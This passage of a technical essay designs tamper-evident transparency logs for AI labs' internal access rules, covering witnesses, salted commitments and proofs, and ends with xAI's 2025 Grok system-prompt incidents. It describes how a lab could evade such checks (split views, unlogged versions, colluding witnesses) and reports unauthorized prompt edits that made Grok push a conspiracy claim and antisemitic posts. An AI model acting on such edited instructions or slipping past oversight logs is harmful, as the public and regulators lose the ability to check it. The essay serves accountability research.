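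Monitors can also require more cosignatures than enforcement points do. If both use the same five witnesses, and enforcement points accept three cosignatures while monitors require all five, any deception requires at least three witnesses to cheat. The lab can still change its rules when two witnesses are offline, while monitors wait for the missing cosignatures. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* raises this idea but leaves open how monitors would obtain the extra cosignatures.

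Niels also suggested making the lab commit to a checkpoint before it learns which witness is asking. This would make it harder for the lab to keep showing each witness the version of the log intended for that witness. The C2SP protocol doesn't work this way, because the lab contacts each witness by name.

### Cosignature timestamps

Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes how a log can also mislead a monitor by repeatedly sending it the same checkpoint, or by releasing later ones very slowly, while everyone else receives newer ones. The log can then add a malicious entry that software accepts but the monitor doesn't see until much later, if at all. Nobody can prove misconduct afterwards, because every checkpoint is genuine and consistent with the others.

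Timestamps on cosignatures largely solve this problem. A cosignature for size 2 dated noon on Tuesday means that the witness had seen nothing larger by then. Once a witness has accepted version 3, it will not cosign size 2 again. After a quorum has accepted version 3, a monitor that requires a full quorum of cosignatures from the past day therefore cannot stay at size 2 for much more than a day, unless 2k − n witnesses cheat. The lab must then request new cosignatures even when no rule has changed. Valsorda (2025), in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, set up a small log that does this once a day.

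The timestamps also help date each policy version. If the witnesses cosigned size 3 at nine o'clock and size 4 at ten, version 4 reached them between those times. The lab may have written or applied it earlier, but it cannot claim a version was witnessed in March if the first cosignatures are from June. A dishonest witness could lie about the time. A reader who allows for up to two dishonest witnesses can use the third-earliest timestamp, because at least one of the three earliest comes from an honest witness that had seen the entry by then.

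### When an entry becomes permanent

Before any witness has cosigned version 3, the lab can replace it freely. If there are five witnesses and the quorum is three, the lab can still replace it after one or two witnesses have cosigned, because at least three others remain who could accept a different version 3. Once three honest witnesses have cosigned, only two others remain, so a replacement cannot reach a quorum. In general, with n witnesses and a quorum of k, the lab can no longer replace a version once n − k + 1 honest witnesses have cosigned it. With five witnesses, that number is three for a quorum of three and two for a quorum of four.

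A lab that abandoned witness 1 would run a serious risk of being caught. Witness 1 would refuse all later checkpoints from the lab because it holds a lab-signed checkpoint that conflicts with the history everyone else sees. Anyone who investigated the refusals could use that checkpoint to prove that the lab had signed two histories.

The window in which a lab can revise or backdate an entry can be very short. Valsorda's log leaves at least one second between checkpoints, mainly to limit the load on witnesses. Mih calculates the worst case as the longest interval the operator allows between checkpoints plus the time the witnesses take to respond. A lab that submitted checkpoints once a day to witnesses that answered within an hour would have a window of up to 25 hours. But these calculations start when the lab enters the new version in the log. If the lab applies version 3 on Monday and enters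 it on Friday, the witnesses' records show only the Friday entry. The lab's software could prevent this by refusing to apply versions that lack cosignatures.

### Backdated stock options

The pay of American chief executives provides evidence that prompt outside recording limits backdating. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, which companies usually set at the market price on the day of the grant. A company can give the executive a hidden gain by recording the grant date as a past day when the price was low.

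Until August 2002, executives could report stock option grants to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on a form due 45 days after the end of the company's financial year, so they often reported them weeks or months late­r. From August 29, 2002, they had to report grants within two business days. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, used this change as a natural experiment. They compared share prices around 1,647 grants to chief executives before the rule with those around 1,578 grants after it, all at large companies, excluding grants that appeared to follow a fixed annual schedule. For each company they calculated the abnormal return, which is the share's return minus the return a standard market model predicted.

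Before the rule, shares had average abnormal returns of -5.6% in the 30 trading days before a grant and 3.7% in the 30 days after it, as one would expect if companies picked the low points with hindsight. After the rule, the returns were -1.0% and 1.0%. Heron and Lie estimate that about 80% of the pattern disappeared.

They also grouped all 3,735 unscheduled grants made under the new rule, including those at smaller companies, by how long the executive took to file.

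| Filing delay (trading days) | Abnormal return over the 30 days before the grant | Abnormal return over the 30 days after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| 2 | −1.2% | +1.9% |
| 3 | −1.8% | +2.6% |
| More than 3 | −3.1% | +7.3% |

For grants filed within one day, neither figure differs significantly from zero. If executives had been good at predicting the market, or had held back good news until after their grants, the filing delay should not have mattered. Greater scrutiny after the Enron scandal does not explain the differences between fast and slow filers under the same rule, though it might explain a general decline in backdating. However, executives chose when to file, so some slow filers may have delayed because they were backdating. The table therefore cannot show how much they would have backdated if forced to file at once.

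The SEC recorded when each form arrived, which limited how far back an executive could plausibly date a grant. It did not have to check whether the board had made the grant on the stated date. Witnesses would do the same for policy versions. But about a fifth of the grants missed the two-day filing deadline, and the price pattern was strongest among those filed latest. A lab could also enter its rules late, so someone would need to compare each version's stated date with the date of its first cosignatures and ask about long gaps. A backdated access rule would leave no trace like the pattern in public share prices that let Heron and Lie detect backdated grants.

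### Gossip, newspapers and blockchains

The designers of Certificate Transparency expected users to compare checkpoints with each other, a practice called gossip. Gossip has the advantage that anyone can take part, whereas a witness group open to everyone would be vulnerable to an attacker who enrolled thousands of fake members. Syta and colleagues therefore regard gossip as a complement to witnesses. But gossip detects a split view only after somebody has relied on that view, and only if the victim can reach honest people. An attacker who controls the victim's network can block gossip, and one who has already delivered malicious software can switch off the check. In the 2024 talk *Modern Transparency Logs*, Valsorda concludes that gossip does not work against the compromise of a whole system. Sigsum describes its use of witnesses as a kind of gossip that happens before anyone accepts an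 entry.

Gossip is an especially poor fit for an AI developer's access policy. Millions of people use website certificates, but a lab owns every system that enforces its internal rules. A dishonest lab would not let those systems compare the policy history they receive with the one shown to outsiders.

Printing hashes in a newspaper, as the timestamping company Surety did, makes it hard to show different values to different people, because every copy of an issue is the same. But the newspaper prints whatever hash the lab supplies, without asking for a consistency proof, so somebody has to verify consistency later. A lab could use newspapers as a cheap backup in case its witnesses closed down or lost their keys, but not as a replacement for the witnesses.

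A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly under fixed rules. Zhou (2024), in *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, built a blockchain program that acts as a witness for Sigstore's public log of software signatures. The program accepts a new checkpoint only if it comes with the log operator's signature and a valid consistency proof. It runs on Scroll, a cheaper network that regularly records proofs of its state on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. A reader can then follow a chain of evidence from Ethereum to the log entry.

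Zhou used a blockchain partly because a government might order several witnesses to comply at once. Ethereum had 1,060,822 validators, the accounts that confirm its transactions, in August 2024. One company can run many validators, so there may be fewer independent parties, but coercing enough of them would still be much harder than coercing five organisations. However, readers must run software that can verify Ethereum's current state, and must trust Scroll's program and Zhou's as well as the log. Zhou also acknowledges that the design adds fees and complexity. An AI lab could anchor a checkpoint this way once a day to protect against a state that controls most of its witnesses, and rely on ordinary witnesses for speed.

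### The witnesses that exist in 2026

Google's TrustFabric team, which develops transparency logs, runs ArmoredWitness, a network of 15 small devices with open-source hardware and software, each kept by a trusted custodian. According to Transparency.dev, all 15 count as one "reputational unit" because TrustFabric operates them. Having 15 devices protects against theft, failure and pressure on individual custodians, but a reader worried about Google should count them as one witness. Google also develops AI models, so ArmoredWitness would not be an outside witness for Google, and Anthropic or OpenAI would be relying on a competitor if they used it.

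Sigsum's first standard list of production logs and witnesses, published in 2025, contains two logs and three witnesses. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, says that Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis operate the witnesses, and acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent. This shared ownership makes them closer to one independent witness than to three. Rudberg expects future lists to add more independent witnesses.

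The shared Witness Network publishes lists of logs that need witnesses. Witnesses can load these lists automatically, so a lab that joined would not have to negotiate with every operator separately. At least three operators use the lists, but mostly for trial services. As of April 2026, Google's team was running a development witness and a staging witness, which is used for final testing before full service, and was still preparing a production witness, according to Transparency.dev. In November 2026, IPng Networks had a testing witness and a staging witness, but no launch date for its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a fifth witness, whose operators warn that it may well run into bugs and that its alarms do not wake anyone at night.

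There are too few reliable witness operators with no ties to one another, so an AI lab that wanted seven independent production witnesses in late 2026 would probably have to recruit most of them itself. Capacity is not the obstacle, since IPng tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second, and a policy log might need a few requests a day.

The lab would also have to plan for witnesses that shut down. In *Handle historical Sigsum policies* (mchack-work), a developer describes a product whose old proofs stop working when its maker removes a retired witness from the list of trusted ones. Sigsum avoids part of this problem by never changing a published list and giving each new list a new name. A policy history that a court may want in twenty years needs the same kind of permanent record, showing which witnesses were trusted at each date.

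### Who could witness for an AI lab

Mih's draft bars a lab from witnessing its own log because a witness run by the log's operator is only a replica. Rival labs could serve as witnesses, since they have the strongest motive to expose misconduct and already have engineers who can run a reliable server. Syta and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for website certificates, in which issuers cosign for one another. Rivals would learn little, since checkpoints reveal only the log's size and how often it grows. But a few labs that all witness for each other might collude, especially if each had an entry it wanted to rewrite.

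Organisations that evaluate AI models are more obviously on the public's side, but they often depend on labs for access and sometimes for money. Universities tend to last a long time and have little to gain from a lab's secrets, although many accept research funding from AI companies. Starling Lab's *Witness Servers* (2024) is a loose precedent. In this project, whose partners include Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, several institutions archive the same web page at the same time and sign what they find.

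Being paid by the lab is less likely to corrupt a witness than an auditor, because an auditor exercises judgement and can be lenient without leaving proof. If a witness cosigns two conflicting checkpoints, its signatures prove that it did so, and anyone who obtains both checkpoints can publish them. The greater danger is that a lab stops paying a witness that refuses to cooperate and hires a more compliant one. Syta and colleagues assume that a list of witnesses stays valid for three years or more. If witnesses served fixed terms of that length and were paid from a fund that several labs contribute to, they would lose less by refusing.

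A regulator does not need the lab's money and may have the power to demand checkpoints. It is a strong witness against a lab acting alone, but a weak one if the head of state and the lab's chief executive conspire. The government could also order its universities, evaluators and companies to sign a false checkpoint and keep quiet about it. Foreign bodies could mostly ignore such an order, though a foreign government might withhold cosignatures to disrupt a lab it saw as a competitor.

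With seven witnesses and a quorum of five, it takes three witnesses to create a split view or block the log. If no government, parent company or funder has power over more than two of the seven, none can do either alone. Two American witnesses, two in the European Union, two in Britain and one in Japan would meet this limit for governments, but not for funders if the lab paid for three of them.

Some designs group witnesses explicitly. Syta and colleagues suggest regional groups with separate thresholds, and a Sigstore developer writing as haydentherapper has proposed a similar two-level quorum, with one group for each organisation or other trust domain. The number of groups that must approve a checkpoint affects how easily the log can be split or blocked. Suppose there are three regions with three witnesses each, and a region approves a checkpoint when two of its witnesses cosign. If any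 two regions are enough, two conflicting checkpoints can overlap in just one region and one witness within it, so the lab can split the log with one dishonest witness. If all three regions must approve, the lab needs a dishonest witness in every region, but two witnesses in any one region can block the log by withholding their cosignatures.

Whoever controls the list of witnesses can bypass all these safeguards. New witnesses have no stored checkpoints and will accept whatever history the lab gives them first, so a lab that could replace all seven at once could also replace version 3. To prevent this, readers should accept a new list only if it is recorded in the log under a checkpoint that a quorum of the old witnesses has cosigned. Each new witness should start from that checkpoint.

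## What to record about each rule change, and how to keep it confidential

Witnesses make it possible to detect whether the lab has changed or reordered its log entries, but they don't ensure that the entries cover all of the rules. If the lab logs only its main policy file, an administrator can widen access through a setting kept somewhere else, and every proof will still succeed. The lab therefore has to decide what a version includes and what to record about each change. It also has to keep the rules from people who would use them to attack it.

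### What counts as a change to the policy

Access-control decisions usually depend on more than one file. *Prezta* (Wei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of information that can affect a decision: attributes of the requester, such as a role or group; the request itself; attributes of the thing requested, such as its type or label; and the context, such as the time or the requester's network address. Someone who changes any of these can change the outcome without editing the rule.

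Suppose that a lab's main policy file contains this rule:

```
allow   copying of weights
if      the requester belongs to the group "weights-operations"
and     the model has the label "internal"
and     one member of the group "weights-approvers" agrees
```

On Monday, weights-operations has six engineers, weights-approvers has four managers, and the lab's newest model is labeled "restricted", so this rule does not apply to it. No other rule allows copying.

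| Day | Change | Who can copy the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | None | Nobody |
| Tuesday | An administrator relabels the model "internal" | 6 engineers, if a manager agrees |
| Wednesday | An administrator adds the group "all-research", with 400 other people, to weights-operations | 406 people, if a manager agrees |
| Thursday | An administrator adds to weights-approvers a program that agrees to every request | 406 people, with no human approval |

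The policy file has the same hash on all four days, so a log of that file alone would show no change.

Access can also widen through a new role, an exception for one person or an emergency permission. A new release of the enforcement code might widen it too, by treating a model with no label as "internal" instead of refusing the request. A complete version therefore covers the rule files, the membership of every group and role they mention, the exceptions and emergency permissions, the lists of approvers, the labels on models, and a hash of the software that interprets them. The lab can hash each component separately, list the hashes in a manifest, and log the hash of the manifest. Relabelling a model would then change the logged hash.

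*Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) describes gittuf, a working system that does something similar for source code. It controls who may change which parts of a git repository. Each of its "policy states" contains all the rule files, the keys of the people who may approve changes to them, and the number of approvals required. An append-only log lists every policy state. One attack gittuf is meant to expose is an administrator briefly disabling a rule, making a forbidden change and then restoring the rule. On large, busy repositories, gittuf added less than 4% to storage and took less than 0.59 seconds to verify each change. Bloomberg was testing it when the paper appeared. Unlike a lab's access policy, gittuf's rules are visible to anyone who can read the repository.

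Information that differs for every request, such as the time and network address, belongs in the decision record rather than the policy version. A temporary permission that the software grants automatically under an existing rule also belongs in the decision record. A standing permission, or a change in who qualifies for a temporary one, is a policy change. Readers of the log should watch for a lab that writes one very broad rule and then treats every later grant as a decision rather than a policy change.

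### The fields of an entry

A full entry for version 3, which gave the executive a week of unlogged use, might look like this:

```
version          3
previous entry   hash of the entry for version 2
policy digest    hash of the manifest for version 3
effective from   2 March 2026, 09:00 UTC
expires          9 March 2026, 09:00 UTC
author           the administrator who wrote the change
reason           "Executive evaluation of unreleased model"
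approvals        two signatures, each covering all the fields above
```

The text that approvers sign needs to include the version number and the previous entry's hash, even though the Merkle tree already fixes the order of entries. Approvers sign before the lab adds the entry to the tree, so their signatures cannot cover its position. If the signed text does not identify the previous entry, an administrator can resubmit an old, properly approved version.

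Gittuf had this flaw. Each approval of a code change identifies the state before and after the change, so an old approval can't be reused, but gittuf's policy files had no such protection. According to GitHub's *gittuf's policy can be rolled back to prior valid versions* (2026), anyone who could add to gittuf's log could reinstate an earlier policy if the current holders of its main keys had signed it. The attack left a trace in the log, but gittuf's checks accepted the old policy as valid. The developers fixed this by giving each policy file a number that must rise by one whenever the file changes. Similarly, if the lab returns to the version 2 rules after the executive's week, it should log them as version 4, with new approvals, even if the text is identical.

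Readers can compare the effective time, which the lab supplies, with the witnesses' timestamps. The expiry time matters because the policy changes when a temporary permission lapses, even though nobody edits it. If the entry includes the expiry time, readers can work out which rules should have applied at any moment, and the lab cannot extend the executive's one-week permission without a new entry.

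The approvals must come from people whom the previous version names as approvers. Otherwise an administrator could write a version that appoints two friends as approvers and have them approve it. Gittuf applies this rule to its main keys. It also checks each change against the policy in force at the time, so it still accepts a former approver's signatures on earlier changes. A lab's log must be checked the same way, or every approver's departure would appear to invalidate part of its history.

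Nobody can verify the stated reason from the log alone, but recording it commits the lab to an explanation before anyone knows whether the change will cause an accident or a lawsuit.

*SCITT Architecture* (2026), a standard from the IETF, which sets technical rules for the internet, covers signed statements about products in a supply chain. The service running the ledger checks that each statement meets a policy before recording it, then issues a receipt. A policy log could likewise reject entries with missing fields or too few approvals. A lab that runs its own log could skip this check, so monitors should repeat it.

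### Canonical serialisation

People and programs can write the same rule in many ways. These two lines of JSON, a common format for settings, mean the same thing:

```
{"group": "weights-operations", "action": "copy"}
{"action":"copy","group":"weights-operations"}
```

If the same policy is written with different characters, its hash will differ. Canonical serialisation is a fixed procedure for turning a policy into bytes, so that the same policy always has the same hash. It might sort the fields and group members alphabetically, remove optional spaces, write all times in UTC and encode accented letters consistently.

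Without such a procedure, an honest lab might be unable to reproduce the logged hashes after moving its rules to a new database. An investigator would struggle to distinguish it from a dishonest lab that had altered a text and blamed a database move. The lab should also keep the exact bytes it hashed, so that nobody has to reconstruct them.

The procedure must also reject texts that different programs interpret differently. If a JSON text contains `{"limit": 1, "limit": 100}`, some programs use the first value and others the last, so a monitor could read a limit of 1 while the enforcement point applied a limit of 100. The manifest must also include a hash of any text that a rule refers to, because a line such as "apply the standard exceptions" has the same hash whatever those exceptions are.

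Names need consistent spelling too. Valsorda's keyserver, a public directory that lists encryption keys by email address, removes surrounding spaces and converts addresses to lower case before logging them, because owners are unlikely to search for every variation of their address. A lab could do the same with the names of people and models.

### Emergencies and frequent changes

An engineer trying to stop a theft of model weights at night cannot wait for two approvers to wake up. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem for requests for private data such as phone records. Officials authorise urgent requests orally and complete the paperwork afterwards, so a logging system cannot block every request that lacks paperwork.

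A lab can handle an emergency with two entries. It logs the first before the permission takes effect, giving the author, the rule and a short expiry time, such as four hours. Within a couple of days it logs the second, which refers to the first and adds the approvals and the reason. If the second entry doesn't appear by the deadline, monitors know that somebody used an emergency power and that nobody has approved it since. The rule about who may use emergency access belongs in the ordinary policy, where approvers can consider it in advance.

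Logging the emergency entry first should cause little delay, because Valsorda found that collecting cosignatures added less than a second. The entry can also be small. In a poster that lists break-glass access among Sigsum's possible uses, Möller describes 128-byte entries containing only a checksum, a hash of the signer's public key and a signature.

Changes in group membership are more troublesome to record because people join, leave and switch teams all the time. Suppose a lab makes 500 such changes a day. A prototype by Hicks and colleagues could process 102 requests a second, so it would need about five seconds for all of them. The bigger problem is that human readers could miss version 3 among hundreds of routine transfers, so the lab might combine routine changes into batches. Hicks and colleagues suggest a time limit as well as a maximum batch size, so that no entry waits indefinitely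 for a batch to fill.

Each batch must list every change in order, not just the result. If an administrator adds the executive to weights-operations at 10:05 and removes them at 10:50, the executive has 45 minutes to copy a model, but hourly lists of members at 10:00 and 11:00 would be identical. Batching also lets changes take effect before outsiders have any evidence of them, so it is best kept for low-risk groups. Any change that widens access to weights or switches off logging should get its own entry before it takes effect.

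The lab can also log a snapshot of all memberships once a day. A reader who applies the changes logged since Monday's snapshot to that snapshot should get Tuesday's. If the result differs, the lab has failed to log a change or has logged one that never took effect. If neither change was logged, the comparison would miss the executive's 45 minutes, because the group would be back to normal by the next snapshot.

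### Why a lab would not publish the text

A foreign intelligence service that read the full text of version 3 would learn who can use the unreleased model and whose approval they need. A complete policy would also reveal the names of secret projects and the systems that hold the weights, and its list of exceptions would show an attacker where the controls are weakest.

Software companies have a similar concern about software bills of materials, which list the components inside a program and which regulators increasingly require. *zkSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment in which even a minimal list that satisfied the regulations led to a 77% success rate in developing working attacks. Cisco treats its lists as "proprietary and confidential" and restricts how customers may share them. An access policy also names people, whom attackers can bribe or threaten.

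A log that hides the text of its entries still reveals their number and timing. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a way to log secret court orders, warns that a criminal organisation in an area with little crime might change its behaviour merely on learning that a local judge had approved some surveillance. At an AI lab, a burst of policy changes might reveal that a new model was nearly ready. The key directory CONIKS hides its number of users by adding dummy entries, according to *TAP* (Reijsbergen, Maw and colleagues, 2022). A lab could do the same, but it would need to prove to some outsider that the dummies were empty, because otherwise it could hide a real policy version in one.

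### Ways of hiding the contents

An ordinary hash protects short, predictable text poorly. Suppose each rule names one of 3,000 employees, one of 50 models and one of 20 actions. An ordinary computer can hash all three million combinations in seconds, so anyone who knew the format could find the rule that matched the logged hash.

A salt prevents this. The lab generates a long random string, the salt, and computes

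```
commitment = SHA-256( text || salt )
```

Frankle and colleagues use a salt of 256 bits. An outsider who guesses the text correctly cannot confirm the guess without the salt, and there are far too many possible salts to try. To open the commitment, the lab reveals the text and the salt, and the reader repeats the calculation. As with any hash, the lab cannot feasibly substitute another text. The lab should use a new salt each time. If it reused one, identical texts would have identical commitments, and outsiders could see that version 4 had restored the rules of version 2.

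Frankle and colleagues also mention Pedersen commitments, which keep the text secret even from someone with unlimited computing power. But a lab with a large enough quantum computer could open a Pedersen commitment to a false text. Hashes are probably better for a policy log, where preventing false texts matters more than keeping a secret for ever.

If the lab makes a single commitment to the whole entry, it has to show a reader the whole entry or none of it. With a separate commitment for each field, the lab can show a regulator that version 3 switched off logging without naming the executive. It can also leave the version number, effective time and expiry public. Every field needs its own salt, since a reader who received a shared salt with one field could use it to check guesses about the others.

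Salted commitments make it hard to search for a person. The executive's name has a different commitment in every entry, so a regulator looking for every rule about the executive would have to ask the lab to open the name field in each entry. Valsorda's keyserver solves the equivalent problem with a verifiable random function, which works like a hash with a private key and a public key. Only the holder of the private key can compute the value for a name, but anyone with the public key can check that a value is correct, and each name has only one correct value. The lab could give the regulator the executive's value, and the regulator could then find every matching entry without further help. The public still couldn't test guesses at the name, but would see that the same unknown person appeared in entries 3, 7 and 12.

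Valsorda can also stop supplying the value for a person who asks to leave the directory, so that anyone who has not already stored it can no longer find that person's entries. This helps privacy, but a lab could use it to shield an executive, so regulators should obtain and keep the values for senior staff in advance.

The lab might also publish the text later, once the model is public or the systems have changed. Frankle and colleagues would require each judge to publish the date on which an order's secrecy ends. They quote Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, who observed that courts often forget sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. If each policy entry included a public release date for its text, anyone could list the overdue texts. But a text that appears two years after the executive's week comes too late to stop misuse and can only deter or punish it.

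The lab can get quicker scrutiny by showing the full text to a few cleared readers. Hicks and colleagues store the contents of each request in the log, encrypted so that only the auditors and the person concerned can read them. A lab would do better to log only the commitment and store the encrypted text elsewhere, because nobody can remove text from an append-only log, even if the encryption later fails or an auditor's key leaks.

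### When the text is lost or withheld

If the lab deletes the text and salt of version 3, the log entry for that version still proves that the policy changed on 2 March, but not what changed. Valsorda saves each encryption key before logging its hash, and points out that losing the key would look exactly like refusing to show a malicious one. The keyserver's monitoring tool reports an error when it finds a hash with no matching original.

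The lab can reduce this risk by depositing each text with an outside holder, such as a notary or a government archive, before logging the commitment. The holder recomputes the commitment from the text and salts, checks that it matches the lab's, and signs a receipt, which the lab includes in the log entry. Earlier proposals for overseeing wiretaps also relied on deposits. Frankle and colleagues describe one in which courts and auditors can decrypt stored copies of all the intercepted data.

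A holder with the complete access rules of several AI labs would be a tempting target for spies. Each lab could encrypt its texts and split the key among, say, five organisations so that any three could recover it. But a holder who receives only an encrypted text cannot check that it matches the commitment, so the lab could deposit nonsense in place of version 3. Spot checks would not help much, because auditors who open 20 of 200 deposits at random have only a 10% chance of finding a single false one. It would be safer for the holder's staff to check every text on an isolated computer at the lab and take away only the encrypted copy.

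The lab and its regulator should agree in advance that failure to open an entry counts as a finding against the lab. Hicks and colleagues take this approach, having auditors report any entry they cannot decrypt as invalid. If investigators accepted accidental loss as an excuse, a lab would have a reason to lose any embarrassing policy version. Deposits make the rule fairer, because a lab that used them properly would still have a copy after a fire or disk failure.

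### Logs for court orders and private data

The design by Frankle and colleagues is the closest published model for checking secret decisions against rules. In the United States, a judge can order a technology company to hand over a suspect's data and keep the order secret. Under the design, the judge posts a commitment to the order on a public ledger. The police or another agency then posts a commitment to its request, with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the request matches the order without revealing anything else about either. The company posts a similar commitment and proof for the data it supplies.

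Frankle and colleagues built three kinds of proof and tested them on messages of up to 1,232 bytes.

| What the proof establishes | Time to check, for the longest message |
|---|---|
| The author knows the text behind a commitment | A few milliseconds |
| Two commitments contain the same text | A few milliseconds |
| A commitment contains the same text as one of 100 others | 40 milliseconds |
| A commitment contains the same text as one of 1,000 others | 338 milliseconds |

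Every proof was 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create on a 16-core computer. A lab could use proofs of the first kind to show that a new commitment was not just random bytes, but it could still delete the text afterwards. The set proofs could show that an approver was on the approved list without identifying them.

Frankle and colleagues' method also lets judges calculate national totals without disclosing their own figures. Each judge splits a number into twelve random-looking shares and sends one to each regional appeals court, and the courts jointly compute the sum. All twelve courts would have to collude to recover a judge's number. With 1,000 judges, the courts needed less than 20 seconds to compute the sum after receiving the shares. AI labs could use the same method to publish their combined number of emergency overrides. At least three labs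 would have to take part, because with only two, each could subtract its own number from the total to find the other's.

This design depends on several parties with different interests. Frankle and colleagues assume that judges log their orders honestly, and accept that no technology can force a log to match events. If the agency or the company makes a false entry, the other can notice and report it, but if they collude they can log nothing. At an AI lab, the requester, approver and administrator all work for the same company, so this mutual checking would be much weaker. The proofs also require a one-time setup, and anyone who kept its secret random numbers could forge proofs, so a lab must not run the setup alone. In August 2018 the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges, according to MIT News.

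The system by Hicks and colleagues, called VAMS, relies on auditors who read the entries. A police force or medical researcher logs each request for somebody's data, and the auditors check the requests for misuse. VAMS labels each entry with

```
label = Encrypt( key: requester's code for the person,
                 text: provider's code for the person || n )
```

where n changes in a predictable way with each request. To strangers, the labels look unrelated. People who know both of their codes can compute the label for each n in turn, and stop when they find no matching entry. A policy log could use such labels to hide the fact that three entries concern the same executive, which a verifiable random function would reveal. But a dishonest lab could skip a value of n, and the reader would stop too soon.

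Hicks and colleagues built two versions of VAMS. The slower one, based on a blockchain, processed 40 requests a second, which is more than enough for the United Kingdom's roughly 750,000 requests for communications data a year, or one every nine seconds during working hours. They too assume that the requester and the data provider do not collude. They criticise Frankle and colleagues' design for its trusted setup and for building legal compliance into proofs when auditors already exist. For a lab with one competent regulator, encrypted texts and human auditors would probably be simpler than proofs. Proofs would be more useful to people the lab will never allow to read its rules, such as foreign governments and the general public.

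### Proofs about a secret policy

With each new version, a lab could in principle publish a proof that the policy exempts nobody from logging, that enough approvers signed, or that no approver benefited from the change. Outsiders could then check these properties of version 3 without learning the executive's name. Several recent systems have some of the components this would require.

ZkSBOM, a system by Sorger and colleagues, lets a software company commit to its list of components in a public log. When a flaw is discovered in a component, a hospital can ask whether its software contains that component and receive a verifiable yes or no, without seeing the rest of the list. In tests on more than 43,000 real lists, every operation took less than a second. A lab could commit to its list of logging exceptions in the same way, and a regulator could verify that the executive's name was not on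 it. But the answer covers only the exact name in the query. The answer could truthfully be "no" even if the list included a group the executive belonged to, or identified the executive by employee number.

Prezta, by Wei and colleagues, deals more directly with access policies. It is for industrial equipment, such as the devices in electrical substations, which often lacks the computing power to evaluate complicated rules. The requester's computer therefore evaluates a signed policy and sends the device a proof that it did so correctly. The prototype passed 323 of 389 standard tests for XACML, a language for writing access policies. Creating a proof usually took about 28 seconds, and checking it took tens of milliseconds. However, Prezta uses the proofs only to show that the evaluation is correct and does not try to hide the policy.

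*INTCC* (2026) describes proofs that a hidden record of a program's actions complies with a policy the parties have agreed on. An AI lab would also need to keep the policy itself secret while proving something about it. A limited search of research papers in late 2026 found no system that does this for access policies in a public log.

Stating precisely what to prove may be a bigger obstacle than speed, since a lab could spend several minutes on a proof for each new version. "Nobody is exempt from logging" has to cover nested groups, relabelled models, temporary roles and the default settings of the enforcement code, and a proof that left out one of these would be valid but misleading. The proof would also apply only to the logged version, which may differ from the rules in force. Until somebody builds such a system, outsiders who want to know whether version 3 exempted an executive will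 need someone they trust to read the text.

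## Why a published history can omit the rules in force

Even a trusted reader sees only the versions that the lab entered in the log. If an administrator loads version 3 directly into the enforcement point and never logs it, all inclusion and consistency proofs still succeed, and the witnesses have done nothing wrong, because nobody has altered or removed an entry. The lab could even give a valid proof that no entry exempts the executive from logging.

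A log can show that an entry is present and unchanged, but not that the lab entered every rule it applied, which is known as the completeness problem. No AI developer publishes its internal access rules, so the best evidence of how this problem arises in practice comes from another kind of text that some developers publish.

### The Grok prompts

A system prompt is the instructions a developer places before each conversation with a model. It shapes the model's answers and does not decide who may use or copy the model, so it is not an access policy. But staff can change it within minutes, and an outsider who reads the published copy cannot tell whether the running system uses the same text.

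Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had three incidents with the prompts of its chatbot Grok in 2025. In February, users noticed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking for confirmation. The company reversed the change once people pointed it out. At the time, xAI deliberately let users see the prompt, so they could catch the change without a published history.

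The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok's reply bot on X began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that somebody had modified the prompt without authorisation and had circumvented its review process. It promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on "every prompt change". xAI did not say in the statement who had made the change or how they had avoided the review.

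An exception to the promise came to light less than two months later. On the night of July 7, xAI updated some code, and for the next 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI explained that the update had brought old instructions back into use. It quoted the lines it held responsible, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history. He called the company's manual process for updating that history inadequate and suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it went into use.

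Willison later updated the post twice without withdrawing the finding about the missing line. Both updates concern a separate report, relayed in the post, that Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, was refusing to reveal its prompt. He wrote that the refusal may have been a display fault, and that a prompt Heavy appeared to reveal may have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found by searching the web.

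The omission may well have been accidental. If xAI's explanation is right, an engineer changed the code that assembles the prompt, and perhaps nobody touched the file that staff copied to GitHub. An access policy can change the same way, so a complete policy version must include a hash of the software that interprets the rules. Witnesses would not have detected the problem, because the published history was internally consistent. Outsiders learned of the missing line only because xAI quoted it in an apology, which a company trying to hide a rule would not do.

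### A history that stops

xAI continued to publish its prompts for a while. A few days after the July incident, it adjusted Grok 4's prompts and shared the details on GitHub, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reposted. In November 2025, a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, found prompts in the repository for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as the text that xAI adds to requests from outside software. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no prompts for their most advanced systems.

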